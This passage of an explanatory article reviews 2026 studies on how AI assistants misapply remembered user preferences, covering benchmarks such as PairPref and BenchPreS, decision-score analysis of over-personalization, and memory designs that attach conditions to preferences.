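In another pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. Their prepaid wristband has enough credit for anything in the first case, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending a pour-over in the first case and the one recommending house drip in the second. When it wrote its own answers, it again recommended a pour-over in the first case, but in the second it began "Skip the urn", suggested spending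 the credit on food, and proposed walking to another coffee shop later.

Lu and colleagues then tried a stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true of the user without applying to the situation. When choosing replies, Claude Opus 5 wrongly followed the preference less often (3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%), but it also followed it less often when it should have (67.6%, down from 76.4%). The effect on written answers varied among the five models tested. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, while Kimi K3's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell slightly.

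### Are the models really this bad?

The coffee example shows one reason for doubt. The benchmark counts the second answer as a failure, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might be glad to be told to skip the urn. The memory doesn't specify how far the user would compromise, just as "I like JetBlue" doesn't. Some of the measured failures may therefore be disagreements about an unstated condition. The hot-food pair is a clearer case because the user's companion would suffer.

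GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and other models did most of the checking. Two people reviewed 200 pairs after the researchers had revised situations in 107 of them. Both reviewers agreed with the labels on all 93 unrevised pairs, which is reassuring, but they didn't review the original versions of the other 107, which the tested models received.

A second concern is that an AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the written answers, and nobody checked its scores against human judgements. False positives can't explain most of the preference use reported in the table, because when Lu and colleagues removed the memories from the prompts of six models, the judge's average score for preference use fell from between 65 and 88 out of 100 to between 7 and 17. But the success rates depend on the judge's verdicts on whether an answer suits a situation, and those are harder to trust.

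The scoring also leaves out pairs in which either answer offers alternatives without choosing between them, such as "X if you're alone, but Y with company". Such an answer states the condition this benchmark is about, but Lu and colleagues exclude it because the model already has information about whether the user is alone and should commit. That is reasonable here, though a booking assistant that hasn't yet seen the fares should give a conditional answer. The exclusion doesn't explain the low scores. Between 6% and 18% of pairs dropped out for this reason or because an output was invalid, and if we counted all of these as successes, the best model would still succeed on only about 29% of pairs.

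*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with their memories and one without. With an ordinary prompt, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%, and called the rest ties. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked questions where memories made a large difference, so these aren't typical conversations, but users often didn't want the personalization. AI judges chose the answers with memories more often than users did. On the clearest comparisons, GPT-5.2 chose them 67% of the time, compared with 45% for the users.

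### Jokes for the court clerk

Some conditions on preferences come from social norms. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave ten models the memories of invented users who liked things such as emojis, a humorous tone or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages to recipients such as a bank loan officer or a tax agent. Three annotators had agreed on which preferences suited each message. For example, bold formatting might suit a message to the tax agent, but jokes wouldn't.

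Every model remembered the preferences and could list them all when asked, but the models often applied them where they were unsuitable. One model, for example, signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the suitable preferences, but also 86% of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 did best, applying 87% of the suitable preferences and 41% of the unsuitable ones. Mistral 7B applied even fewer unsuitable preferences, 38%, but only because it applied few preferences of any kind.

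A better prompt helped a lot here. When Yoon and colleagues told the models to leave out preferences that didn't suit the task, the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro used unsuitable preferences fell from 86% to 13%, and it still applied 85% of the suitable ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 53% to 14%. These results probably differ from those in *PairPref* because the exceptions are more obvious. Yoon and colleagues kept only clear cases, and most people know not to joke with a court clerk. In *PairPref*, the model has to infer from a wristband's balance or a friend's hiccups that a preference about food or drink no longer fits.

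*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) looked at conditions that a request implies. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. For each request, the model had to decide whether to ignore a preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. People correctly ignored 86% of the irrelevant preferences, while the four models, all from 2025 or earlier, ignored between 6% and 38%.

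Feng and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that more capable models did worse at this. GPT-5 scored 12%, below GPT-4.1 at 28% and DeepSeek-V3 at 38%. But Qwen2.5-7B, by far the least capable of the four, scored lowest, at 6%.

Their remedy infers intent from the wording of a request, as Lin and colleagues' listener does. Someone who wanted to fall asleep to a strong beat would probably have mentioned the beat. The system has a language model generate the request the user would have made for each possible intent. It then favours intents that are likely given what the assistant remembers about the user and whose generated request is close to the real one. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, this method handled 83% of the preferences correctly, compared with 55% for an ordinary prompt. Just reminding the model to consider whether each preference applied lowered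 the figure to 24%.

### Asking for an answer changes the decision

A model that misuses a preference may fail to detect that the preference doesn't apply, may detect this but still decide to use it, or may decide not to use it but then write a response that does. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, tried to distinguish these failures in four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used data from Yoon and colleagues and from Feng and colleagues.

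The models did well when they only had to label each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". Gemma 4 31B correctly chose "Suppress" for 99% of the preferences that were unsuitable for the formal messages. But when it wrote the messages, an AI judge gave it 9.4 out of 10 for leakage, which means using preferences it should have left out.

Jang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the correct label from a model's internal activity. These worked well even when the prompt asked only for an answer, so the information was still present while the model was answering. The researchers then asked for labels and an answer in the same call. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model followed a wrong label more often than it failed to follow a correct one. The labels were less accurate than when labelling was the only task. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, had correctly suppressed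 84% of the unsuitable preferences in the formal messages when it only had to label them, but suppressed 19% when it also had to answer.

To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured a decision score at the moment when the model chose each label:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A score of −1 means a 27% chance of "Apply" if there are only two options. Scores rose when the prompt mentioned that the model would also have to answer the user, even before the model had written any of the answer. For Ministral 3 14B on the formal messages, the average rise was 2.4, enough to raise a 27% chance to 81%. Asking this model for a fixed phrase such as "Task completed" as the second step had little effect, so the rise wasn't caused simply by having a second step.

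Scores rose for both suitable and unsuitable preferences. In nearly every case, the chance that a random suitable preference outscored a random unsuitable one stayed the same, within the margin of error. The models still distinguished the two kinds, but they now applied both too readily.

This suggests two remedies. One is to subtract the average rise from each score before the model picks a label. That increased the smallest model's rate of correct suppression on the formal messages from 15% to 71%, but the model also stopped applying some suitable preferences. The other is to ask for the labels in a separate call and put them into the prompt for the answer. The table gives the leakage scores for the formal messages on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

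| Model | Answer only | Labels and answer in one call | Labels in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The separate call did this without making the models noticeably worse at using suitable preferences. It helped less on the data of Feng and colleagues, where leakage with explicitly stated preferences fell from between 8 and 9 to about 5, roughly the same as with a single call for both. The models judged those preferences less accurately to begin with, and a separate decision can't be better than the model's judgement. Giving another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, a larger reasoning budget barely changed its leakage, so more reasoning didn't replace the separate step.

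The same bias might explain why the models in *PairPref* chose suitable replies but wrote unsuitable answers. It might also explain why the stricter prompt did little for most of them, since they still had to decide whether the preference applied and write the answer in one call. This is a plausible guess, as Jang and colleagues didn't test those pairs or models that large. It is consistent with a result from Lu and colleagues, who used a classifier to judge only whether a preference applied, without writing an answer. The classifier labeled the preference as applicable in 88% of the situations where it applied and 25% of those where it didn't.

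### Memories with a condition attached

All these tests give the model a preference without its condition and leave it to work out the exceptions. An assistant could instead learn the condition from earlier conversations and store it. *CUPID* (2025) tests whether models can learn such conditions, using 756 histories in which users' feedback reveals preferences that hold only in certain contexts. The model has to infer which preference applies to a new request. None of the ten models reached 50% precision or 65% recall, so they often inferred the wrong preferences and missed relevant ones.

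Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, built a memory that stores each preference as a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". The system adds up to ten global preferences to every prompt and retrieves non-global ones when they seem relevant to the request. It classes a preference as global if its condition includes a word like "always", or has fewer than three words and no specialised terms. If the user never mentioned a preference's condition, the system could easily class that preference as global and apply it too broadly.

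Hao and colleagues tested the system on maths and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions. The assistant solved 55.2% of the tasks, compared with 54.3% for one with no memory, and users had to type less. But the improvement seems to come from another part of the system, which learns which memories to retrieve based on each user's reactions. Without that part, the same condition-and-action memories lowered the success rate to 52.0%, and putting all of them into the prompt lowered it to 50.9%. The small model they used often treated the stored rules as background data instead of instructions, and followed ordinary prose more readily. The researchers didn't compare the same memories with and without their conditions, so it remains unknown whether the conditions themselves help.

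Retrieval can't determine whether most conditions are met, because it selects memories on the same topic as the request. In *PairPref*, a classifier judged the preference relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. A stricter relevance threshold also discards useful memories. When Hannoon and colleagues included only memories similar enough to the request, the share of answers that wrongly used a memory from another part of the user's life fell from 56% to 24%, but the share that failed to use a helpful memory rose from 23% to 71%.

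Grouping the memories under headings such as "health" and "finance" worked better. When models could add headings as needed, wrong use of memories fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, and failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly. Grouping keeps a medical condition out of an answer about a bank loan. It would not help the traveller, because the memory about JetBlue belongs under travel whatever the fare.

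The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026) stores rules of the form "when X, do/don't Y", and a model that reviews recent interactions can later make a rule's condition more precise. If the traveller rejected a JetBlue flight that cost $150 more, "when booking flights, choose JetBlue" could become "when booking flights, choose JetBlue unless it costs much more". The traveller would have to catch the first mistake, though, and the threshold for "much more" could still be any amount up to $150.

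A simpler precaution is to record the circumstances in which the user stated the preference. The memories in Hao and colleagues' system already include the user's original message and its place in the conversation, though the system uses these mainly for retrieval. If the stored memory about the traveller read "likes JetBlue (said when JetBlue was $220 and Delta $200)", a later model would have a reason to ask before spending an extra $150.
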